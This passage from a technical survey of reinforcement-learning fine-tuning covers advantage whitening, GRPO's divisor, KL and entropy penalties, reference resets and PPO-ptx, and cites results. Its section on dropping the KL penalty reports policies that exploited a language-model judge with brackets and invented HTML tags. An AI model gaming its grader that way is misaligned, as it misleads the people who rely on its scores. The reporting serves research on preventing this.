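Adding the mean back reduces the shift in each token's reward but removes it completely only if σ is 1. In a batch of 30-token summaries that all score 3, with no KL penalty, only the last token of each summary has a reward, so the mean over tokens is 0.1 and σ is 0.54. Dividing by σ raises the final score from 3 to 5.57, and the remaining shift adds −0.086 to every token's reward. Ten extra tokens therefore reduce the total reward by as much as a 0.46-point drop in the original score.

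When the average token reward is positive, whitening therefore acts as a small length penalty if the standard deviation is below 1 and rewards extra length if it is above 1. Huang and colleagues did not test this explanation. A program could avoid the effect by whitening each response's score before adding the KL penalties.

### Batch statistics instead of group statistics

GRPO's use of group statistics has drawn several objections. *REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaces these statistics with the mean and standard deviation of the whole batch, typically 1,024 responses or more. The method has no critic but keeps ratio clipping. The basic version can work with a single response per prompt. A second version, for harder tasks, samples several responses per prompt, subtracts the group's mean, and then whitens the result over the batch.

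Group whitening can magnify tiny differences in reward when a group's standard deviation is close to zero. Four responses with scores of 2.00, 2.00, 2.01 and 2.01 get the same advantages as four with scores of 0, 0, 4 and 4. With a reward model, a gap of 0.01 is probably noise. However small the standard deviation, no advantage in a group of $G$ responses can exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$, which is 2.65 for eight responses. Right-or-wrong rewards don't magnify tiny differences, because a single different result among eight already gives a standard deviation of 0.33. The problem is therefore more serious for chat models than for reasoning models.

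Hu and colleagues also prove that the group-whitened advantage is a biased estimate of a response's true advantage. Part of this bias is harmless, since under their definition even dividing by a constant counts as bias. The more serious part arises because each response affects its own divisor. An unusually good response raises the group's standard deviation, which shrinks its own advantage. One response barely changes the standard deviation of a batch of 1,024. The proof covers one prompt at a time, so it can't be used to decide how much weight an easy prompt should have compared with a hard one.

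The team compared REINFORCE++ with GRPO on chat, logic puzzles and mathematics. The last row of the table uses the version of REINFORCE++ that subtracts the group mean, and the other rows use the basic version.

| Test | GRPO | REINFORCE++ |
|---|---|---|
| Chat, Arena-Hard score | 46.8 | 46.7 |
| Knights and Knaves logic puzzles, average | 55.7 | 62.1 |
| AIME 2024, 8 attempts | 19.0 | 21.0 |
| AMC 2023, 8 attempts | 59.2 | 60.5 |
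| MATH-500, 1 attempt | 73.0 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics with Python tools, average of five tests | 22.6 | 24.1 |

On the chat test, REINFORCE++ matched GRPO while sampling one response per prompt to GRPO's four, and its policy stayed closer to the reference model. In the tool-use experiment with Qwen 2.5 7B, PPO with a critic averaged 21.9. REINFORCE++ averaged 1.5 points more than GRPO, but most of that lead came from AIME 2025, where it scored 27.2 and GRPO scored 21.9. GRPO was slightly ahead on AIME 2024.

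In another experiment, the team trained on only the 30 problems of AIME 2024 and tested on AIME 2025. GRPO reached 95% on the training problems but solved none of the test problems with a single attempt at each. REINFORCE++ reached 71% on the training problems and 2.5% on the test problems. With 16 attempts per problem, the reported test scores are 0.4% for GRPO and 40% for REINFORCE++. Solving one of the 30 test problems would give 3.3%, so GRPO's 0.4% can't come from a single round of 16 attempts and may be a misprint.

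None of these comparisons isolates the standard deviation. The basic version of REINFORCE++ also drops the group mean, and the other version computes the KL penalty differently from GRPO. Hu and colleagues cite more direct evidence from later work. ScaleRL, a study with 16,000 GPU-hours of experiments, found batch statistics slightly better than group statistics in efficiency and final performance. DLER, a study of shorter reasoning, found that when long responses were cut off, accuracy declined with group statistics but held steady with batch statistics. *Tricks or Traps* also favored the batch's standard deviation.

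### The dispute over the group's standard deviation

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that GRPO has a difficulty bias in how it weights prompts. GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards for that question. The standard deviation is small when nearly all the responses are right or nearly all are wrong, so those questions get larger advantages. Whitening over a whole batch avoids this bias because it uses the same divisor for every question. The paper proposes Dr. GRPO as an alternative.

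Dr. GRPO removes both the division by the standard deviation and the division of each response's loss by its length. Dividing by length gives long wrong answers a weaker penalty per token. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with Dr. GRPO reached 43.3% on AIME 2024. Liu and colleagues made both changes together, so neither this result nor the shorter wrong answers they observed isolates the effect of the standard deviation.

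Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, defend the division. Their argument depends on curvature, which measures how quickly a gradient changes as the model's weights move. Where curvature is low, a large step is safe. For a simplified policy with one correct answer per prompt, they prove that the curvature of prompt $i$'s success probability $p_i$ satisfies

$$\left\|\nabla^2 p_i\right\| \le 4X^2\, p_i(1-p_i),$$

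where $X$ is a bound on the size of the policy's input features. The factor $p_i(1-p_i)$ is the variance of a right-or-wrong reward. It is 0.25 for a prompt the model solves half the time and 0.0099 for one it solves 1% of the time. GRPO's larger steps on very easy and very hard prompts thus fall where the curvature is low. A common rule makes the step size inversely proportional to the curvature, which would mean dividing by the variance itself. GRPO divides only by its square root. This is more cautious, and it suits the problem because the success probability, and with it the curvature, can change during the step.

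The proof of faster learning assumes that the standard deviation σ, averaged over prompts and training steps, is below 0.4. This can hold even if every prompt is equally hard, in which case dividing by σ only raises the learning rate. A method that doesn't divide by σ could therefore get part of the theoretical gain by taking larger steps. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that a visible advantage also requires prompts that differ in difficulty.

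Both sides agree that GRPO changes the weights. They disagree about whether that is a defect. With exact statistics, GRPO's expected gradient for one prompt is

$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla\left(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\right),$$

so GRPO raises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of the average success rate. An improvement from 1% to 5% on one prompt counts about three times as much as one from 50% to 54% on another. If the model can learn every prompt without losing ground on the others, both objectives lead to the same result and only speed matters. Ge and colleagues' first proof assumes this kind of independence. If progress on one prompt costs accuracy on another, the weights determine which prompt improves, and Liu and colleagues' objection applies. In Ge and colleagues' own measurements, the gradients of different prompts were nearly independent at the start of training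 and became more entangled later.

Their experiments test the question most directly, because the methods share sampling, group mean and optimizer and differ only in the divisor. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on easy and hard subsets of GSM8K, which contains grade-school math problems, and a 7-billion-parameter model on MATH, which has harder problems. The table gives final accuracy with the standard deviation across three seeds.

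| Divisor | GSM8K easy, 1.5B | GSM8K hard, 1.5B | MATH level 2, 1.5B | MATH levels 1–5, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group standard deviation | 97.2 ± 0.4 | 87.1 ± 1.2 | 58.3 ± 0.9 | 85.9 ± 0.6 |
| Minibatch standard deviation | 96.1 ± 0.5 | 85.3 ± 1.3 | 55.7 ± 1.1 | 85.4 ± 0.6 |
| None | 95.1 ± 0.6 | 84.2 ± 1.5 | 54.1 ± 1.3 | 86.1 ± 0.6 |

At 1.5B, dividing by the group's standard deviation gave the best result on all three tests. Every method used the learning rate that worked best without this division, so tuning did not favor GRPO. The gap appeared between steps 100 and 300, when some prompts had become much easier than others. This result contradicts Hu and colleagues' preference for batch statistics, at least for these small models.

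At 7B, the three methods performed too similarly to rank. The model could already solve 68% of the training problems, which left few prompts with mixed results. Another 7B experiment trained on harder problems. On a separate competition test, group statistics scored about 2 points higher than minibatch statistics and 6 points higher than no division, but each method had only one seed.

Small groups also limit how much the choice can matter. With eight responses and right-or-wrong rewards, Ge and colleagues calculate that the division can change the relative weight of two prompts by a factor of at most 1.5. The general maximum is $G/(2\sqrt{G-1})$, which is 2.1 for groups of 16 and 4.0 for groups of 64. An effect of about a point or two is therefore expected at ordinary group sizes, and *Clipping Bottleneck* found that DAPO peaked at about the same level without any advantage normalization.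 The much larger gain in Xu and colleagues' programming runs came from whitening in PPO with a critic, so it is not direct evidence about GRPO's divisor.

Choosing better prompts may help more than reweighting them. Ge and colleagues also tried sampling prompts in proportion to their recent standard deviation, so that training rarely repeated problems the model always or never solved. In the 7B experiment with three seeds, this sampling method reached 87.1%, one percentage point above the undivided method.

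### Value clipping

No published experiment appears to isolate the effect of value clipping in a language model. The robot-control studies found it unnecessary or harmful, and Shen and colleagues note that many language-model implementations leave it out.

Zheng and colleagues tested value clipping only together with operations on the rewards or advantages, so their results do not isolate its effect, and its inclusion in PPO-max does not show that it helps. Huang and colleagues used it in every run. Ahmadian and colleagues removed it only together with ratio clipping and only at λ = 1, where a slow critic adds noise to the advantages but no bias. Removing both at λ = 0.95 could have a larger effect.

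A limit of 0.2 also delays the critic longer when rewards are large. A prediction that stays within this limit needs at least 5 batches to move from 0 to 1, the full range of a right-or-wrong reward, and at least 50 to move from 0 to 10, the reward for a working program in Xu and colleagues' experiments. Huang and colleagues trained on nearly 2,000 batches, so this delay would matter mainly at the start, and they reduced it by starting the critic from the reward model. A useful test would compare training with and without value clipping at λ = 0.95, with everything else fixed, and measure both the critic's error and the final quality of the responses.

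## The KL penalty, the entropy bonus and the reference model

Whitening and clipping change the numbers that go into a PPO update. The KL penalty and the entropy bonus, like ratio clipping, restrain the policy, and each of the three compares it with a different distribution.

### Three limits on the policy

| Limit | Compares the policy with | When that comparison point changes | What the limit allows |
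|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio clipping | The policy that wrote the latest batch | Every batch | Drift that builds up over many batches |
| KL penalty | The reference model, usually the SFT model | Never, in the basic recipe | Large changes that earn enough reward to pay for themselves |
| Entropy bonus | Nothing outside the policy | – | Any change that keeps probability spread out, even toward nonsense |

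The entropy bonus is mathematically a KL penalty with an unusual reference. If $H$ is the policy's entropy at one token and the vocabulary has $V$ tokens, the policy's KL divergence from a uniform distribution is

$$\log V - H.$$

Raising the entropy therefore moves the policy toward a model that picks every token at random. *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes this equivalence and places TRPO and PPO in a separate family of methods that limit the change between successive policies. A robot can often reasonably try a random action, but a random token mid-sentence is nearly always a mistake.

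### The KL penalty in a chat model

Zheng and colleagues compared several ways to restrain the policy when training their 7-billion-parameter chat model. Training converged with all of them, but only a KL penalty or an entropy bonus kept it stable for long. A per-token KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.05 largely removed the late drift seen in runs with only reward or advantage clipping. They report that responses improved considerably while the policy's divergence from the SFT model stayed close to zero. The weaker the penalty, the higher the reward and the greater the drift. Every setting fluctuated early in training.

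Anthropic had earlier used a coefficient of 0.001 and, according to Zheng and colleagues, found that it had little effect. The two results are compatible because the coefficients differ by a factor of 50. For a response with a total divergence of 20 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms), the penalty subtracts 1 point of reward at 0.05 and 0.02 points at 0.001. Reward-model scores for two responses usually differ by much more than 0.02, so the weaker penalty could hardly change which response PPO favored.

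In another test, Zheng and colleagues used the reference model as the sampling policy in PPO's ratio for the whole run, which they compare to learning from an infinite store of old responses. They expected serious damage but saw only some fluctuation late in training. Adding the KL penalty to this setup made training steadier but the final policy worse. If ratio clipping was on, the likely reason is that clipping also held the policy close to the reference model. A token's probability could then rise by only about 20% over the whole run, instead of 20% per batch, which left the policy little room to improve.

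### Why an entropy bonus can run away

Zheng and colleagues gave the entropy bonus a weight of 0.01 and clipped the term at a threshold. With a well-chosen threshold, training was stable but had no obvious advantage over training with the KL penalty. When they changed the threshold by 10%, training failed. They recommend the KL penalty instead.

Their explanation is that entropy enters the loss with a minus sign, so the optimizer can keep lowering the loss by raising entropy, whether or not the responses get better. A simple case shows why the failure can be so sudden. Suppose that one sensible token has an advantage $g$ points higher than each of $n$ useless tokens. The policy that maximizes the expected advantage plus $c$ times the entropy gives the sensible token a probability $p$ that satisfies

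$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{e^{g/c}}{n}.$$

With $g = 0.1$ and $n = 32{,}000$, raising the weight from 0.005 to 0.01 raises the combined probability of the useless tokens from about 1 in 15,000 to 59%. The change is this abrupt because of the exponential. The bonus is dangerous because the vocabulary is large. With only three useless actions, as in a small control task, their combined probability would be about 1 in 7,000 even at the higher weight. The problem can also reinforce itself, because once useless tokens spoil most responses, the rewards no longer separate good tokens from bad ones, so the gap $g$ shrinks and little offsets the bonus.

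A KL penalty with coefficient $\beta$ has a safer worst case. The same calculation gives

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{1-p_{\text{ref}}}\, e^{g/\beta}.$$

If the reference model assigns the useless tokens a total probability of 1%, the KL penalty never pushes that total above 1%, however large $\beta$ is. Too strong a penalty stops the policy from learning but does not push it toward noise.

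*The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the same abrupt change with verifiable rewards. Entropy bonus weights of 0.0001 and 0.001 barely affected entropy, 0.005 held it steady, and 0.01 made it rise sharply. The run with steady entropy was no more accurate than the others.

### Letting the reference move

KL penalties add up over a response, so a fixed reference restrains long responses more than short ones. Suppose a better way of reasoning differs from the reference by 0.01 nats per token. At a coefficient of 0.05, the KL penalty for using it is about 0.03 points over a 53-token summary and 4 points over an 8,000-token solution. If a correct answer earns only 1 point, the penalty on the long solution exceeds the reward. This affects hard problems most, since they tend to need long solutions and large departures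 from what the SFT model would write.

One remedy, which Xu and colleagues used in their programming experiments, is to make the reference a moving average of the policy. After each update, the program sets the reference model's weights to

$$\theta_{\text{ref}} \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta_{\text{ref}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta.$$

With $\alpha = 0.99$, the reference closes 1% of the gap to the policy at each update, so it trails a steadily moving policy by about 100 updates. The penalty then depends on how fast the policy is moving rather than how far it has moved since training began. A sudden collapse still incurs a large penalty, but steady progress incurs little. A slow drift toward the reward model's mistakes also incurs little, which makes a moving reference riskier in chat training than with a verifiable reward.

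Another remedy is to periodically copy the policy into the reference model. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) tested such resets in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They used a form of Dr. GRPO with one gradient step per batch, so ratio clipping had no effect. A larger reward model supplied both the preference labels and the final judgments for TL;DR summaries, and GPT-4.1 Nano supplied both for AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. The table shows win rates against reference responses.

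| Test | No penalty | Fixed reference | Periodic resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | – | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | – | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 0.5B | – | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 1.5B | – | 82.5% | 82.0% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 0.5B | 12.8% | 16.9% | 17.4% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 21.7% | 27.6% | 27.1% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 44.2% | 52.8% | 49.2% |

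On AlpacaFarm, removing the KL penalty lowered scores by 4 to 9 points, which supports Zheng and colleagues' view that a chat model needs one. Resets helped a lot in three of the four summarization tests but did not help reliably on AlpacaFarm.

In theory, resetting the reference model should only weaken the penalty. A round of training that reaches its optimum multiplies a response's probability by a factor proportional to $e^{R/\beta}$, so $i$ such rounds lead to the same policy as one round with coefficient $\beta/i$. In practice, none of the fixed coefficients that Ackermann and colleagues tried on Pythia 1B performed as well as resets. They attribute this to flatter solutions, where small changes to the weights barely affect the reward. As the gradients shrank late in each round, the reward model also became more accurate on the policy's responses. This happened only after the reward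 had stopped rising, so they kept training past that point before resetting. This takes many more gradient steps, so some of the gain may come from longer training.

### Dropping the penalty for checked answers

Many recipes for reasoning models, including Open-Reasoner-Zero, leave out the KL penalty. Unlike a reward model, a program that compares the final answer with the correct one stays just as accurate when the policy drifts from the reference model, so the penalty may only slow learning.

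Ackermann and colleagues tested this on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, by using two different graders for the same task. One grader was a set of rules that checked the answer and its format. The other was a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that was given the true answer and judged correctness. The table gives true accuracy on test problems, with the standard deviation over three seeds for the smaller model.

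| Grader | Policy | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Qwen2.5 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1 ± 0.3% | 44.2 ± 1.2% |
| Rules | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| Language model | Qwen2.5 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7 ± 3.8% | 24.2 ± 1.7% |
| Language model | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |

When rules graded the answers, the penalty lowered the smaller model's score by 8 points and made almost no difference to the larger one. When the language model was the judge, the larger policy collapsed without the penalty. Unpenalized policies learned to exploit the judge by writing many brackets and invented HTML tags. The need for a KL penalty thus depends more on the grader than on the subject, and a reasoning model trained with a learned judge has the same problem as a chat model.

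A rule-based reward can still misdirect the policy, though less severely. When the team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the harder MATH problems without regularization, accuracy on the easiest group rose from 87.0% to 87.9% between steps 250 and 1,000, but fell by 1 to 2 points in each of the four harder groups. The policy seems to have specialized in problems it could already solve, though the changes are small and come from a single run.

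### Long runs with a penalty and resets

Prolonged reinforcement learning (ProRL, 2025) keeps the KL penalty even though its rewards are verifiable. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey with later updates, explains that ordinary training stalls after a few hundred steps because the divergence from a fixed reference builds up until the penalty dominates the objective. ProRL therefore replaces the reference with a recent copy of the policy from time to time and restarts the optimizer.

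NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 for about 16,000 GPU-hours in eight consecutive runs, with a KL coefficient of 0.0001. The team reset the reference model and optimizer when validation scores fell or stopped improving. Accuracy rose by 14.7 points in mathematics and 13.9 in coding, and the score on logic puzzles rose by 54.8 points.

The clearest evidence for resets comes from the first two runs, because later runs also changed the data, the rewards, the number of responses per prompt and the length limit. When the team extended the first run without a reset, its score on Codeforces programming problems dropped sharply. After a reset, training with the same settings kept improving the validation scores. The reset also cleared the optimizer's running averages, so the new reference may not account for all of the improvement. The project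 shows that a model can keep improving over long training with a small KL penalty, but it doesn't establish that the penalty is necessary, since there was no equally long run without one.

A coefficient of 0.0001 looks too small to matter, since a divergence of 80 nats would cost only 0.008 points. GRPO's penalty, however, goes directly into the loss and has a different form. For each token it is

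$$\beta\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1\right),$$

which becomes very large when the policy samples a token that it considers far less likely than the reference does. For a token with probability 0.5 under the reference and 0.0001 under the policy, the penalty is about 0.5 even at this coefficient. Rare tokens of this kind may explain how so weak a penalty could come to dominate the loss.

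The NVIDIA team thinks the case for dropping the KL penalty applies mainly to base models, which have had no supervised fine-tuning and need to change a lot. The team's own model could already write coherent reasoning, which was worth preserving. Cui and colleagues' results fit this view. In their experiments on base models, a KL penalty toward the reference model kept entropy steady but lowered accuracy.

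### Entropy collapse

Without a KL penalty or entropy bonus, reasoning models tend to become very sure of each next token early in training. This is called entropy collapse. Cui and colleagues observed it in 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, trained on mathematics and programming. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. They found that validation accuracy $R$ closely followed

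$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b,$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the data. Accuracy can then rise no higher than $b - a$, the value at zero entropy. For the Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 training steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with a typical error of about 1 percentage point.

The formula describes runs with no intervention on entropy, so it does not prove that accuracy can rise only if entropy falls. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an adaptive entropy bonus, which is active only when entropy is below a target, here the model's entropy before training. The bonus's weight grows by a fixed amount at each step below the target and shrinks by the same amount at each step above it. This prevents the runaway entropy growth that a constant weight can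 cause. Entropy fell at first and then returned to the target, while accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and passed that of the run without a bonus.

High entropy doesn't reliably indicate a good model, though. In Jin and colleagues' runs, entropy had a strong negative correlation with average accuracy on a programming test and only weak correlations with accuracy on most other tests. The adaptive bonus also needs a well-chosen entropy target. The NVIDIA team tried an adaptive bonus but preferred a small KL penalty with a raised upper clipping limit.

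### Acting on the tokens that lower entropy

An entropy bonus pushes on every token, but a few tokens account for much of the collapse. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, calculate what happens when an update changes one token's raw score by a small amount $\varepsilon$. If the token has probability $p$, the change in entropy is approximately

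$$\Delta H \approx -\varepsilon\, p\,(H + \log p).$$

Raising the score of a token with probability $p$ lowers the policy's entropy $H$ if $p$ is above $e^{-H}$ and raises it if $p$ is below. When $H = 1$, the threshold is about 0.37, so rewarding a token with probability 0.6 lowers entropy and rewarding one with probability 0.1 raises it. Penalizing a token has the opposite effect. Ordinary training lowers entropy because a capable model usually reaches correct answers through tokens that already have high probability.

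Cui and colleagues reach a similar conclusion using the covariance between a token's log-probability and its advantage. At the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, this covariance averaged 0.003 across all tokens but 5.65 among the top 0.02%. They tested two ways to limit the effect of high-covariance tokens. Clip-Cov removes a small random share of them from the update. KL-Cov applies a KL penalty to those with the highest covariance, measured against the policy that sampled them rather than the reference model. Over seven mathematics tests, KL-Cov raised average accuracy by 2.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4 points for a 32-billion-parameter model. Raising the upper clipping limit added less than 1 point for the smaller model and slightly over 1 for the larger.

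*Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) instead adds a capped entropy term to each token's advantage. The gradient calculation treats this term as a constant, so training can't increase the bonus just by flattening the policy's distribution.

Most of these experiments used GRPO, but Wang and colleagues also tried their method with PPO and a critic. They score each token by $p(H + \log p)$ and drop tokens with extreme scores from the update, mainly in responses that did badly. One version measures a score's distance from the batch average, and the other measures its distance from the average over the vocabulary at that position. The table gives accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. DAPO500 is a set of 500 problems held out from DAPO's training data.

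| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | DAPO500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 16.15 | 13.75 | 40.98 |
| PPO, batch version | 16.56 | 15.31 | 46.12 |
| PPO, vocabulary version | 17.60 | 15.21 | 44.50 |
| GRPO | 16.88 | 15.42 | 48.03 |
| GRPO, batch version | 19.69 | 16.35 | 49.68 |

The batch version raised PPO's accuracy on DAPO500 by 5.1 points, or about 26 problems. The AIME gains were at most half a problem out of 30. Even with the new rule, PPO scored below plain GRPO on DAPO500, and GRPO gained only 1.7 points there. The PPO comparison run may therefore have been weak for some other reason, such as a poorly trained critic, which would have left more room for any stabilizing change to help.

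## Adding a pretraining or supervised loss to the update

A KL penalty compares the policy with the reference model only on the responses the policy generates during training. If every prompt is a chat request, the policy can get worse at translation without increasing the penalty, because it never generates a translation. PPO-ptx adds a loss computed on pretraining text.

### The PPO-ptx objective

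Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, introduced PPO-ptx to train InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3. It maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[R(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] + c_{\text{ptx}}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\left[\log\pi_\theta(z)\right].$$

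The first part is the usual reward minus the KL penalty. In the second part, $z$ is a passage from GPT-3's pretraining data and $c_{\text{ptx}}$ is a fixed coefficient. For each minibatch, the program computes the PPO gradient and the pretraining gradient separately and adds them before updating the model.

The KL penalty and the pretraining loss also respond differently when the policy stops producing something it used to write. Suppose a text has two equally common continuations, and the policy almost stops using one of them. The policy's KL divergence from the reference model approaches log 2, or 0.69 nats, and can't go higher, because the policy rarely samples that continuation. The pretraining loss can grow without limit, because half of the pretraining examples still contain it. If the continuation's probability falls to 0.0001, the loss rises by 3.9 nats.

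### What InstructGPT lost and recovered

Plain PPO made GPT-3 worse on several standard tests, a side effect that Ouyang and colleagues call an alignment tax. The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models, with a few worked examples in each prompt. SQuADv2, QuAC and DROP test reading comprehension, and HellaSwag tests common sense.

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
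| SQuADv2 (F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| QuAC (F1) | 45.4 | 48.8 | 36.0 | 47.0 |
| DROP (F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (accuracy, %) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The added loss reversed all of PPO's decline on SQuADv2 and QuAC, and about three quarters of its decline on DROP and translation. It helped much less on DROP without worked examples, where GPT-3 scored 27.5, PPO 13.1 and PPO-ptx 15.2. The SFT model scored 15.8 on the same test, so learning from demonstrations may have caused most of the decline.

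Some of the regression may come from a change in style. F1 measures word overlap between the response and the expected answer, so a correct eight-word sentence scores only about 0.22 when the expected answer is one word. HellaSwag avoids this problem because the model chooses between given endings, and PPO lowered that score by only 3 points.

Human raters liked PPO and PPO-ptx responses about equally, but the pretraining text brought back some of GPT-3's faults. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, the 1.3-billion-parameter PPO model gave truthful and informative answers 52% of the time, compared with 29% for PPO-ptx and 19% for GPT-3. The drop with PPO-ptx was smaller at 175 billion parameters, from 75% to 69%.

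Raising the KL coefficient did not substitute for the pretraining loss. Ouyang and colleagues tried coefficients up to 2.0, 100 times their default, on the 1.3B model with GPT-3 as the reference. Scores on SQuADv2 and DROP never fully recovered, and the reward on validation prompts fell sharply. A pretraining weight of 20 or more restored both scores and reduced the reward much less. PPO-ptx still needed a KL penalty. Human ratings were poor with a KL coefficient of 0 or 2 and best at about 0.01 to 0.02.

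### Later evidence from chat models

Zheng and colleagues compared their Chinese SFT, PPO-max and PPO-ptx models on C-Eval, a set of about 13,000 multiple-choice questions covering 52 subjects. PPO-max scored below the SFT model, and PPO-ptx reduced the decline. Because the questions are multiple-choice, longer or chattier answers are less likely to explain the decline than they are on SQuADv2.

The difference between PPO-max and PPO-ptx is unclear. The recipe for PPO-max already includes the pretraining loss, yet PPO-ptx appears as a separate method in the C-Eval comparison. The model labeled PPO-max may have been trained without the loss. If so, the comparison is a direct ablation, but the human preference results could have come from either version.

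The *Qwen Technical Report* (2023), on Alibaba's first Qwen models, describes a more limited need for the loss. With Qwen's reward model, a KL penalty was enough to protect common sense and reading comprehension, but not code and mathematics. This conflicts with InstructGPT's drop in reading comprehension. The Qwen team ties its finding to one particular reward model, and one that favors a different style of answer could push the policy further from short, exact replies.

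Xu and colleagues left the term out because they had too little data, so its value in their dialogue and programming experiments is untested. It might have mattered in programming, where plain PPO cut the SFT model's pass rate on introductory APPS problems by more than half.

### Coefficient, text and compute

The Qwen team found that too large a coefficient on the added loss kept the policy from learning to produce responses that the reward model scored highly, while too small a one barely reduced the alignment tax. InstructGPT used a coefficient of 27.8 at every model size. That value does not carry over to other programs, because its effect depends on the scale of the rewards and on whether the code sums or averages the loss over tokens.

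A fair comparison would also compare models at the same reward. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) reports that translation and reading comprehension scores kept falling as reward rose, and that remedies such as stopping early protected them but led to lower reward. Any change that slows PPO can therefore look as if it prevents forgetting. InstructGPT's coefficient sweeps handle this problem better than its main table because they show reward and test scores together.

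No published InstructGPT experiment isolates the effect of the choice of text. Ouyang and colleagues conclude from the failed KL sweep that the pretraining data is critical, but replacing the KL penalty with PPO-ptx changes both the text and the kind of loss. Applying a KL penalty toward GPT-3 on pretraining passages would separate the two effects.

PPO-ptx also uses far more data. InstructGPT processed eight pretraining examples for each of its 256,000 sampled responses, about two million in all, which doubled the training time. With four examples per response, the loss on pretraining text often rose during training. With 32, human ratings looked better in preliminary runs, but training took several times as long.

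Training plain PPO for the extra time would probably not fix its regressions. When PPO-ptx was trained for twice as long, its scores on DROP and SQuADv2 started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below. Compute matters more when comparing human ratings, because the same budget could have gone toward larger batches or a wider search for settings for plain PPO.

### Imitating the policy's own correct answers

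Reasoning models use supervised losses for another purpose: to learn more from rare successes. *VAPO* (2025), a version of PPO from ByteDance that keeps the critic, adds an imitation loss on responses that the policy itself wrote and the checker marked correct. If $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of those responses, the loss is

$$L^{\text{NLL}} = -\frac{1}{\sum_{i\in\mathcal{T}}|y_i|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{T}}\sum_{t}\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t}),$$

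and the program minimizes the PPO loss plus 0.1 times this loss. The text comes from the current training problems, so the term isn't designed to protect translation or general knowledge.

The average covers only correct responses, which makes the term strongest when success is rare. On the first gradient step, it has the same effect as adding

$$\frac{0.1}{\text{share of tokens in correct responses}}$$

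to the advantage of each of their tokens. If correct responses contain 5% of the tokens, the addition is 2; if they contain half, it is 0.2. On later steps the loss also keeps raising tokens that ratio clipping would have removed from the update.

VAPO scored 60 on AIME 2024 with this loss and 54 without it, a difference of just under two of the 30 problems. Random variation alone is unlikely to explain the gap, since three runs of the full recipe all peaked between 60 and 61, although there is only one score without the loss. The gain could come from the larger weight on rare successes or from bypassing the clipping rule. A run that multiplied the advantages of correct responses but kept clipping would help distinguish the two.

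### Mixing in expert solutions

If a policy never solves a problem, it has no correct solutions of its own to imitate, and GRPO gives that problem no weight either. Several methods from 2025 therefore add solutions from a stronger model.

*Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, LUFFY, which puts one solution by DeepSeek-R1 in a group with seven of the policy's own responses. It computes advantages as Dr. GRPO does, so imitation fades as the policy improves. If all seven responses are wrong, the DeepSeek-R1 solution gets an advantage of 0.875 and each wrong response gets −0.125. The solution's advantage falls to 0.375 if four of the seven responses are right, and to zero if all seven are right.

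Simply adding the expert solution made entropy collapse quickly. The probability ratio should divide the policy's probability for each token by the expert's, but Yan and colleagues set the expert's probability to 1. Each token's gradient is then weighted by the policy's own probability $p$, so the policy learns mostly from tokens it would have written anyway. LUFFY replaces $p$ with $p/(p+0.1)$ in the objective, which changes the gradient weight to

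$$\frac{0.1\,p}{(p+0.1)^2}.$$

A token with probability 0.01 now has a weight of 0.083 instead of 0.01, and one with probability 0.9 has a weight of 0.09 instead of 0.9. An ordinary supervised loss would give both a weight of 1.

Other methods use different rules for when to imitate. ReLIFT alternates reinforcement learning with supervised updates on problems the policy failed to solve. Prefix-RFT gives the policy the opening of an expert solution to complete, and HPT switches to a supervised loss when all the sampled responses are wrong. *SRFT* (2025) applies both losses at once and gives the supervised loss less weight when the policy is uncertain.

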